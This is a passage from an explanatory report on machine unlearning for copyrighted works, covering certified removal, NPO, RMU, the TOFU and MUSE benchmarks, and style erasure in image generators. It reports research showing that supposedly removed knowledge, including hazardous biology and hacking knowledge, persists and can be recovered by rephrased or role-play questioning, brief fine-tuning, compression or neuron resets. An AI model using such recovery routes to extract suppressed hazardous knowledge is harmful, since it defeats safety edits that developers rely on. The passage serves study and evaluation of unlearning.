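An earlier design puts the works in a searchable store outside the weights. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, trained a small model only on text with few or no restrictions, such as public-domain books and openly licensed code. Other works went into the store, which records every token along with a numerical summary of the text before it. When the model writes, the system looks up the passages whose summaries are closest to the current one, checks which tokens came next in them, and mixes those with the model's own prediction:

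$$P(\text{next token}) = \lambda\, P_{\text{model}} + (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\text{store}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. To remove a novel, the developer deletes its entries. This is exact at the level of a single sentence, because the weights never trained on the novel.

Min and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text that the model had mostly not trained on, the store reduced average perplexity from 19.0 to 12.0. Pythia, a model of similar size that had trained on such text directly, scored 11.3. The store helped least with books, reducing perplexity on Books3 from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with Pythia's 12.6. Larger stores worked better in every category, so some of that gap might close, but the models had only about 1.3 billion weights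 and the figures may not hold for a modern one.

The store gives an author who withdraws consent a legal advantage. It plainly contains her text, so nobody has to extract passages to prove that a copy exists, and the developer needs her permission for as long as it keeps her entries.

All of these designs require the developer to sort its data before training. If a restricted work ends up in the public part, only full retraining will remove it. Min and colleagues warn that their sorting is imperfect, since a book can be out of copyright in the United States but protected elsewhere. FlexOlmo's public part is web text that a classifier filtered to remove news and creative writing, and a classifier will miss some.

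The novelist's developer has already trained its model, so it would have to retrain once to adopt any of these designs. It could simply leave her books out when it did.

### Certified removal

Researchers have also looked for edits to a finished model that come with a proof. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined the standard that most later work uses. Write $\Theta'$ for the edited model and $\Theta_R$ for the reference model. Removal is certified with bounds $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and $\delta$ (delta) if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

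$$\Pr[\Theta' \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in T] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ exchanged. The number $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the largest ratio allowed between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose someone has a test for whether a model trained on the novelist's books, and it wrongly flags 5% of reference models. With $\delta$ at zero, $\varepsilon$ limits how often the test can flag edited ones:

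| $\varepsilon$ | Largest permitted ratio | Most edited models the test could flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 10 | 22,000 | over 99.99% |

A certificate with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 is therefore a strong promise, and one at 3 is hardly a promise at all.

#### The update for simple models

The advertising formula can be simplified to a single weight, sales $= a \times$ advertising, and fitted to three records with spending of 1, 2 and 3 and sales of 2, 4 and 9. The weight that minimises the squared errors is 37/14, or about 2.64. Without the third record it would be exactly 2. We can get from 2.64 to 2 without refitting the formula. The third record's pull on the weight is its spending times the formula's error on it, $3 \times (2.64 \times 3 - 9) \approx -3.21$. The resistance of the remaining records is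 the sum of their squared spending, $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Dividing the pull by the resistance gives about $-0.64$, and adding that to 2.64 gives 2.

With more than one weight, the same step reads

$$w^{-} = w^{*} + H^{-1}\Delta,$$

where $w^{*}$ is the trained weights, $\Delta$ is the removed item's pull and $H$ is the curvature of the error on the remaining data. For formulas that minimise squared error, Guo and colleagues show that the step lands exactly on the reference model, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. For other simple models, such as classifiers that choose between two answers, it lands slightly off. That small error can reveal what the developer removed, so they hide it by adding a random term during the original training. Each removal uses up some of this cover, and when it runs out the developer has to train again from scratch.

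In Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound, the error grows in proportion to the number of items removed if they are removed one at a time, and with the square of that number if they are removed together. Under this bound, the novelist's 20 books would use up 20 times as much of the allowed error as one book if the developer removed them singly, and about 400 times as much if it removed them in one batch.

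In a test on a million photographs of scenes, a removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. The model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, though its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. But the certificate covered only a simple classifier on top of a large network, which had been trained on other photographs that the researchers treated as permanent.

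Unusual items were the hardest to remove. Among handwritten digits, the oddly shaped ones needed the biggest corrections. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026), which also studies a simple model, finds that the noise needed for the same certificate varies about tenfold from item to item. Work by a writer with a distinctive style would probably be among the hardest to remove.

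#### Neural networks

The one-step update works because a simple model's error has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. A neural network's error has many low points, and correcting the weights near one of them doesn't show which one training would have reached without the books. According to *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025), all the earlier theoretical work it cites assumes the bowl shape. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a workaround that adds artificial curvature so that the error near the current weights resembles a bowl. *SoK* (2026), a survey, warns that methods for neural networks often rely on smoothness that modern networks may lack.

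*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither assumption. The developer shrinks the weights to a fixed overall size, then continues training on the retained set only, capping the size of every update and adding random noise after each one. The noise gradually obscures whatever was specific to the forget set, while training on the retained data restores the rest.

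The method adds noise gradually because adding it all at once would destroy the model. Koloskova and colleagues give a formula for how much noise a single step would need. By a rough calculation, for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ of one in 100,000, every weight would receive noise about ten times as large as the length of the entire list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). Spreading the noise over many steps doesn't reduce the total in the basic version of the method, but it lets training repair the damage between steps.

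Their certificate is also weaker than it first appears, because it requires only that some procedure that never used the forget set would give nearly the same result. Koloskova and colleagues mostly compare the edited model with a reference model that has been through the same noisy fine-tuning, and that model could be worse than an ordinary reference model. A developer could even satisfy the definition perfectly by replacing all the model's weights with random numbers. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) therefore requires an edited model to fit the retained data well in addition to being certified. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to limit the accuracy lost to the noise.

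Some evidence suggests that the certificates mean something in practice. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tested whether several methods left traces of the removed data, using small photographs and Shakespeare's text. The certified methods passed. For methods without a proof, the audit often showed that the true $\varepsilon$ was above 50, which is effectively no protection. But the test conditions were far from those of a commercial chatbot, and Bogen and colleagues point out that researchers developed nearly all the methods with proofs for models that sort things into categories. A developer that promised the novelist a certificate for a large language model today would be promising something nobody has shown how to deliver without ruining the model.

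### Why differential privacy is not a shortcut

Differential privacy limits each item's influence during training, before anyone requests removal. The usual method caps how far each training example can push the weights and adds noise to mask the remaining influence. The definition has the same form as certified removal, but it compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on all but one item. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the developer could honor a removal request without changing the model, since it is already close to one that never trained on that item. Guo and colleagues confirm that this would count as certified removal.

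The limit is never zero, however. Bourtoule and colleagues observe that a model with $\varepsilon$ at zero for every item could not learn anything from its data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that differential privacy does not carry out a later removal request.

The bigger problem for authors is that the limits add up. Suppose a developer guarantees an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 for each book. Taking out the novelist's first book can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 1.65. Taking out the second can change it by another 1.65, and so on through all 20:

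$$e^{0.5 \times 20} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

Her combined $\varepsilon$ is 10, at which a test could recognise practically every model trained on her books (see the table above). The guarantee no longer rules out this worst case, though the real influence of her 20 novels may be much smaller. To give her a combined $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the developer would have to guarantee 0.025 for each book, which takes far more noise.

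Even assuming a limit for each book is generous, because training software usually works with passages. If each passage is 1,000 tokens, her 20 books contain about 2,000 passages, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 per passage adds up to 1,000. Extra copies on pirate sites would raise the total further.

This arithmetic does not apply when the definition of certified removal covers a whole forget set. Guo and colleagues defined certified removal for one item, but Koloskova and colleagues define it for any group, so under their definition a developer could remove all 20 books with a single $\varepsilon$ of 0.5.

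Achille and colleagues describe a version of differential privacy in which removing all of an artist's works would make no noticeable difference. The developer has to treat everything by one author as a single item during training, which again means knowing who wrote each file. It also has to add enough noise to hide two million tokens, rather than the 1,000 in a single passage. Strong limits already reduce accuracy severely on much easier problems. In Guo and colleagues' test on house numbers, a fully private network with an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1 for ten removals read 22.7% of the digits correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

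## Approximate unlearning in language models

Most developers trained their current models without shards, removable modules or added noise. Unless they retrain from scratch, they have to edit the finished weights and hope the result is close to the reference model. Editing is cheap. Suppose the novelist's developer makes five passes over her two million tokens and trains on an equal amount of other text to protect the model's other abilities, for a total of 20 million tokens. If a trillion-token training run costs $50 million, the edit costs about $1,000, which she could pay out of her fee. It is much harder to tell how close the edited model is to the reference model.

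### Training in reverse

A language model learns by lowering its loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set $F$. It adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average loss

$$L_F(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $y$ is a piece of text from the forget set and $x$ is whatever comes before it.

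This loss has no upper limit. Cutting a token's probability from 50% to 5% raises the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 5% to 0.5% raises it by another 2.3. Each further tenfold cut adds the same amount, even after the model has stopped predicting the token, so the procedure never converges and somebody has to decide when to stop it.

Novels make this worse because most of their tokens are ordinary English. After "she opened the", any competent model, including the reference model, would predict "door". Gradient ascent penalises that prediction anyway, and in doing so changes weights that the model also uses to predict the word in other writers' work.

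The usual repair is a retention term, which continues normal training on a sample of the retained set $R$. The developer then minimises

$$-L_F(\theta) + \lambda L_R(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the retained text counts. Researchers call this gradient difference. It protects the kinds of text in the sample, but the first term still has no limit and can eventually outweigh the second.

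### A loss with a floor

Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) in 2024 to stop this runaway. It borrows from a training technique that shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one, but it keeps only the rejected answer, which is the forget text. Let $r$ be the probability the edited model gives a passage divided by the probability the original model $\theta_0$ gave it:

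$$r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}, \qquad L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\Big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\Big].$$

The developer minimises this loss, which cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the same push as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. With $\beta$ at 1, the push fades like this:

| Passage's probability, compared with the original model | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
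|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1 | 0.18 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 0.02 |
| One thousandth | 1 | 0.002 |

Gradient ascent and NPO start with equally strong updates, but NPO's updates weaken on passages that have already become unlikely. With a smaller $\beta$, they weaken later, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, credit NPO's bounded objective with avoiding gradient ascent's divergence. However, NPO stops once a passage is unlikely, even if the model retains the underlying information.

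Two later variants appear in most comparisons. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the passage. AltPO also rewards the model for giving a plausible alternative answer.

### Teaching the model a different book

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, the best-known early experiment, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, forget the Harry Potter novels. They trained it on replacement text instead of suppressing the original. They had noticed that penalising the model for predicting "Harry" in "My name is Harry" mostly damages its grasp of "my name is".

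To make Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter novels, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked for tokens whose probability rose, since those depended on the books. They also listed about 1,500 distinctive expressions with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They used both to estimate what a model that had never seen the novels might have predicted at each point, then fine-tuned the original model on those predictions. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training.

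After Eldan and Russinovich trained a language model to forget the Harry Potter books, it rarely continued prompts with wizards, and its scores on general tests barely changed. They released the model so that others could try to elicit any remaining knowledge of the books. Lynch and colleagues found in 2024 that it answered questions about Harry Potter roughly as well as the original model.

### Scrambling the model's internal representations

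At each layer, a model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of that text. Representation misdirection, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and edits these numbers. Li and colleagues developed it in 2024 to remove hazardous knowledge. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2,$$

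where $h$ is the representation at one chosen layer, $u$ is a random direction, $c$ is a large number and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the retention term. On forget text the representation turns into large random noise, and on everything else it should stay as it was.

A 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes RMU as flooding the model with "junk", which makes its text incoherent. Removing the junk undid much of the unlearning.

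RMU also works only if the model can distinguish the text to be forgotten from other text. That may be feasible for virology, but the novelist's prose looks a lot like other literary fiction. The noise would probably either appear for other people's novels too or appear only for sentences very close to hers.

### Tests on invented authors and real books

To judge these methods, researchers need a reference model trained without the data to be removed, which normally requires expensive retraining. The TOFU benchmark, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this expense by using 200 invented authors, each with a short biography and 20 questions and answers. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Producing the reference model takes only another short fine-tuning run, on the remaining authors. The invented authors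 don't appear on the web, so the model can't have learned the answers from its other training data.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model's answers with the reference model's. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that the test found no clear difference. A score of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that the model forgot 92% of the material. With two forgotten authors there are only 40 questions, so the share of answers scoring below some cut-off could differ by about 30 percentage points between the two models before the result counted as significant at the usual 5% level.

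MUSE, which Weijia Shi, Jaechan Lee and colleagues published in 2024, uses real writing, with a forget set of either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. It scores six properties. Three concern the owner of the text: whether the model still recites it, whether it still answers questions about it, and whether a membership inference test reveals that the model trained on it. The other three matter more to the developer, and cover whether the model keeps its remaining abilities and how well the method handles larger forget sets and successive removal requests. For the novels, the text to keep comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki, which is sensible because the reference model would know the plot from fan writing anyway.

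Neither benchmark measures style, or what a book contributes to answers that never mention it.

Early results were poor. Maini and colleagues found that none of their baseline methods unlearned effectively. Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite the targeted text and answer questions about it to some degree, but only one avoided serious leakage on the membership test, and the methods often damaged the models' general ability.

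### High scores beside high leakage

Scores have risen a great deal since then. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compared six methods on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct after fine-tuning the model on all 200 TOFU authors. Two of the methods suppress output by steering the model through its prompt, without changing its weights. Their forget quality was 0.266 and 0.405 when forgetting two authors and almost zero when forgetting 20. The four methods that edit the weights did much better, so Gupta and colleagues tested them further with varied questions.

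| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Leakage under varied questioning, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

The scores for 20 authors are based on 400 questions, so they are better evidence than the scores for two authors. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO therefore work by TOFU's own standard.

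For the leakage column, a second language model rephrased each of the 40 questions in eight ways, for example as role-play or as a sentence to complete, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and scores above 0.2 counted as leaks. Translating the plain questions into seven other languages recovered far less. Only 33 of 1,116 responses leaked, though this test measured leakage differently, by overlap in wording. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a post about the study, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

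The leakage figures probably overstate what the models retained. In the study's main example, the model unlearned with SimNPO correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model that had never trained on him could guess that from his surname. A human annotator who checked ten responses disagreed with the automatic score on three, two of which were false answers that had been scored as leaks.

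Gupta and colleagues compared the edited models with the model before unlearning. Comparing them with the reference model under the same questioning would be more informative. If the reference model "leaked" 70% through lucky guesses, NPO would have removed nearly everything it could, whereas a 10% leak would mean NPO had removed very little.

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tests a harder case, in which the user deliberately brings some of the forgotten facts back into the conversation. The test covered seven methods and 40 TOFU questions. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones slightly more than the original model's did (0.544 against 0.529). A new method, EASE, leaked least. Some of the overlap may come from the model repeating what the user had just typed, but a reader who pasted in one of the novelist's chapters would create much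 the same situation.

### Whether the knowledge comes back

Developers keep training their models after they release them, and so do other companies if the weights are public. A little more training might restore what an edit removed. One objection to tests of this is that the extra training may teach the facts again rather than recover them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether fine-tuning recovers unlearned facts or teaches them anew. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts that a method had supposedly removed, then asked it about others that it could not infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The model could hardly have learned those answers from the fine-tuning, so they must have remained in the weights. An equivalent test for a novel would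 be to fine-tune the model on the first half after unlearning and see whether the second half came back.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by researchers who ran similar experiments, explains why so little training is enough to reverse unlearning. Unlearning cuts the link between a question and its answer but leaves the structure that produced the answer, and restoring the link is easier than building a new structure.

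An unlearning method that failed can look robust if it is judged only by how much accuracy a model regains with further training. The benchmark paper *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) used Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from several models, then gave each a fixed amount of further training. Llama 3.1 8B regained an average of 30 percentage points of accuracy, almost all of the 31 it had lost. Zephyr 7B regained only one point, but it had barely forgotten anything, since its biology score had only fallen from 64.5% to 63.9%.

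Some recovery tests exaggerate how much knowledge remains after unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that certain tests put substantial new information into the model, and that results varied a lot from task to task. This criticism applies less to Deeb and Roger's result than to most, because they tested facts that the extra training left out. Other attempts at recovery fail. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, describes switching off the internal signal that makes a model refuse, to see whether forgotten biology knowledge would return. Only one edited model, which used a variant of RMU, allowed a proper test. Its accuracy did not recover, so the edit had probably done more than teach the model to refuse.

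*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about Deeb and Roger's research, warns that facts a model learns by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. The evidence comes from a single dataset. If the finding holds more widely, TOFU makes every method look more effective than it would be on the novelist's books, because the model learns about TOFU's fictitious authors by fine-tuning just before the test. It learned the novelist's books during the main training run, along with a trillion other tokens.

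#### Compression

Before releasing a model, developers usually compress it by storing each weight with fewer digits. This can accidentally reverse unlearning, because most methods change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities. If an edit changes a weight from 0.43 to 0.41 and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.4 and the edit disappears.

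In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge language models keep after unlearning. With methods that try to preserve general ability, the models kept on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values per weight. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a forum post on their finding, points out that a developer who tests the full model and ships the compressed one may not notice. Developers can easily catch the problem by testing the version that users will get.

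#### Looking inside the weights

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models that other teams had edited to remove knowledge about hacking, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the figures. Some of the models scored close to 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. Yet 14 of the 23 models still gave the text of the correct answer the highest probability on most questions they had known the answer to before the edits. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again.

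NPO and SimNPO were among the methods that seemed to block an answer only in the last layers, after the model had largely computed it. This is consistent with their losses, which depend only on the output probabilities. The easiest way to lower an output probability may be to change the computation just before the output.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested Llama models on both TOFU and MUSE. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal representations to identify which texts belonged to the forget set. It still worked after every major type of unlearning, including on models with high forget quality. This is weaker evidence than a recovered answer, because the classifier could also pick up differences between the texts themselves. The evidence is strongest if the same classifier fails on the reference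 model.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, report a more robust method. Before each update, they remove the representations that the forget text shares with other text, so that the edit changes only what is specific to the target. This approach suits novels, which share nearly all their language with other books. But they tested it on hazardous facts, and a plot or a narrator's voice is a less definite target than a fact. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), current unlearning approaches still fail after a few steps of training aimed at recovering what was removed.

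### Lost abilities and repeated requests

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on Llama 3 models of up to 8 billion weights, with 20 TOFU authors as the main forget set. Ten methods, including NPO and SimNPO, failed on retained performance. Gupta and colleagues found that general ability stayed fairly stable under NPO, but they used a different measure. They averaged several scores, including questions about real authors and world facts, while Tiwary and colleagues checked whether the models' answers still contained the right names. A model can keep its general knowledge and still become vague about authors it was not meant to forget.

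The paper's own repair raised the retained scores for nine of the methods. The original model drafts every answer, and the system rejects drafts to which the edited model assigns a much lower probability. This counts as output suppression in this report's terms, and it requires the developer to keep running the model the author objected to.

Standard tests can also miss damage caused by unlearning. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated questions to find harmless knowledge that unlearning had destroyed. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 98.7% of these questions, which the original model could answer. Ordinary users would encounter far fewer of these failures, because the researchers were deliberately searching for them.

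In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 scientific records and tried to remove 200 of them using gradient ascent with retention, NPO with retention, and SCRUB, which trains the model to match the original on retained text and diverge from it on the rest. To pass, a model had to defeat a membership inference test, change at least half as much on the forgotten records as retraining would change it, barely change on the retained records, and have perplexity no more than 10% worse. No setting passed all four tests. Some badly damaged models would have passed on membership inference alone, because a model that predicts everything poorly shows no sign of having trained on anything.

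These experiments mostly test a single request. A developer with many licensed authors would receive many, and Shi, Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearning methods could not handle successive requests. If each edit starts from the last edited model, the damage adds up, and later training may restore some of what earlier edits hid. The developer could instead return to the original weights each time and remove the work of everyone who has withdrawn so far in a single edit. But it would have to keep the original model and every withdrawn text indefinitely. Under the Munich court's reasoning, storing those weights in Germany would itself infringe copyright in any work memorised in them.

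### Garbled text under the author's name

Approximate unlearning often leaves a model generating wrong text about an author's books, whereas an author who asks for removal probably expects it to generate nothing about them. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found the text from the NPO model too degenerate for some of the tests. A reader who asked such a model for the opening of a novel might get a real sentence followed by nonsense, under the author's name.

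Fluent errors could be worse, because they can misrepresent a creator or her work. AltPO rewards plausible alternative answers, and TOFU's questions ask for facts such as an author's birthplace. Applied to a real novelist, AltPO would train the model to state a false birthplace. Eldan and Russinovich's method trains the model on a systematically altered version of the book, which somebody has to prepare. A detective with a limp and a dead sister might become a detective with a cough and a dead brother. A model that presented the altered version as the novelist's plot would come closer to "distortion" in section 14 of the German Act than the original training did.

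Her claim would not be certain to succeed. The Munich court left the section 14 question open when GEMA complained about garbled lyrics, and a judge might doubt that anyone takes a chatbot's plot summary for the author's own work. Models also invent things about minor novelists without any unlearning, so she would need to show that the edit made the errors worse. Her advantage over GEMA's lyricists is that the developer would have trained the model towards the alterations on purpose. In France, where she need not prove harm to her reputation, the claim looks stronger still.

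A developer can avoid most of this by training the model to decline questions about her books. Refusals would move the model further from the reference model, but she might still prefer them, so it would be reasonable to ask her before choosing a method.

### What the novelist would get for her 20 books

*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) separates three conditions that people tend to call forgetting: never having known something or having forgotten it exactly, having forgotten it imperfectly, and knowing it but not acting on it. The evidence from hacking questions and invented authors suggests that current methods mostly produce the third, with some imperfect forgetting. That might satisfy the novelist if she mainly wants the model to stop reciting her work, but not if she wants her contribution removed from it.

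The model can recite little of her work, at most about 6,400 words across the 20 books if it memorised them to the same extent as *Sandman Slim*. A developer could find those passages and apply NPO only to them, with a retention term. The forget set would shrink from two million tokens to about 8,000, which should do much less damage to the model. Ordinary prompts would then probably stop producing the passages, in the compressed model too if the developer checked it. The Munich ruling covers these passages, so a modest edit could deal with most of her legal claim there. Someone with the model's weights might still recover some of them.

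Running the edit over all 20 books is harder to justify. The other 99.6% of her text left only a diffuse influence, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a method removes that. The edit would certainly push the model away from two million tokens of mostly ordinary prose, which the reference model would predict about as well as the current model does. Unless the edit were unusually precise, it would cost the developer $1,000 and leave the model less like the one she asked for.

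## Removing artists' and musicians' works from image and music generators

People who use an image generator often ask for an artist by name, as in "a lighthouse in the style of Van Gogh". The name gives the developer something specific to edit, unlike the novelist's diffuse influence on a chatbot. Most unlearning research on image generators therefore tries to break the link between an artist's name and the style it produces. This technique, called concept erasure, takes little compute and often works on ordinary prompts, but the model keeps most of what it learned from the artist's pictures.

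### How concept erasure works

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise step by step. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. When a user asks for a picture, the prompt affects these predictions through cross-attention layers, in which each region of the unfinished picture draws on the words of the prompt. The weights in these layers turn "Van Gogh" into numbers that steer the picture towards swirling brushstrokes, and many erasure methods edit these weights.

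In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which researchers still use as a baseline. The developer freezes a copy of the original model and trains a second copy to change its noise prediction as follows:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \;\rightarrow\; \epsilon_0(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_0(x_t, c) - \epsilon_0(x_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, $c$ is a prompt naming the artist, $\epsilon_0$ is the frozen model's prediction with or without that prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. The bracketed term is the change the name makes to the prediction. If, for one pixel, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", the name adds 0.3. With $\eta$ at 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the edited model steers away from Van Gogh whenever a prompt names him. If this works, a user who asks for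 a lighthouse in Van Gogh's style still gets a lighthouse, but in a different style.

Unified concept editing (UCE), which followed in 2024, needs no training. It replaces the cross-attention weights $W_0$ with the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert W c - W_0 c^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in P} \lVert W c - W_0 c \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ is the list of names to erase, $P$ is a list of names to preserve, and $c^{*}$ is a neutral substitute such as "art". Afterwards "Van Gogh" has roughly the effect that "art" used to have, while "Monet" should work as before. A computer can solve this directly, much as it can fit the advertising formula. A method of this general kind in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) erased 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

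ESD and UCE need only an artist's name, not her pictures, so a developer can erase her style without knowing which files in its training data are hers.

An image-to-image model alters a picture the user supplies, so it may have no artist's name to disconnect. In 2024 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and JPMorgan Chase presented a way to remove content from such models after human moderators flag it. UT Austin News' *Machine 'Unlearning' Helps Generative AI 'Forget' Copyright-Protected and Violent Content* reports that the researchers believe it is the first unlearning method for image-based generative AI. That is true only in a narrow sense, since ESD had already erased styles from text-to-image models. Radu Marculescu, one of the project's leaders, said developers previously had to scrap the model and retrain it without the unwanted data.

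### An artist's style and an artist's pictures

Suppose an illustrator finds that 300 of her pictures were used to train an image generator, and asks the developer to remove them. Copyright generally protects her pictures but not her style, so if she also wants the generator to stop imitating her, she is asking for more than copyright gives her. Concept erasure roughly meets that additional request, but it doesn't remove her pictures' influence on how the model draws faces or folds of cloth. Users who don't mention her name can still benefit from that influence.

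Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, point out that users can trigger an artist's style by describing the brushstrokes and textures. The model may also have learned the style from other people. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training images a model needs to recognisably imitate a person's face or an artist's style. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of 400 classical and 400 modern styles, scored how closely these resembled the training images, and looked for the number of training images at which the scores jumped. The threshold was between 200 and 600 images, depending on the subject and the model.

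If other illustrators had published 250 imitations captioned with her name, a model trained without her 300 pictures might therefore still imitate her. This reference model would have kept her style, so concept erasure would move the original model further from it. But the threshold is only a rough guide. Verma and colleagues assumed that all styles are about equally easy to learn and that every image contributes equally, because testing one concept directly would have cost about $10 million in training runs.

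Counting an artist's pictures is also difficult. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only about 60% of images whose captions mentioned a person or style actually showed that person or style. A developer that deleted every file captioned with an artist's name would therefore delete many unrelated pictures and miss any of the artist's pictures whose captions left out the name.

A model can learn an artist's style after its initial training, even if that training included no paintings. In *Opt-In Art* (2024), researchers trained a model only on photographs, then added a small set of extra weights trained on a few works by one artist. Its imitations matched those of models trained on huge collections of art, according to user studies and automatic tests. Even after a perfect removal, anyone with the model's weights and a handful of an artist's pictures could use the same method to imitate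 that artist's style.

Removing the pictures themselves requires data-point unlearning. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) explains that concept erasure cannot precisely remove one training image while keeping related content, because it defines its target by meaning. Some methods target single images, but a removed image can reappear when the developer later removes others.

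Narrow targets are hard even for concept erasure. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) tested erasing combinations such as dogs in the style of Van Gogh while keeping cats in his style and dogs in other painters' styles. The erasure method ESD removed the combination in 91% of cases, but the model then got the style right for only 5% of the other subjects. A request to remove a single painting would have an even narrower target.

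### Damage to other artists

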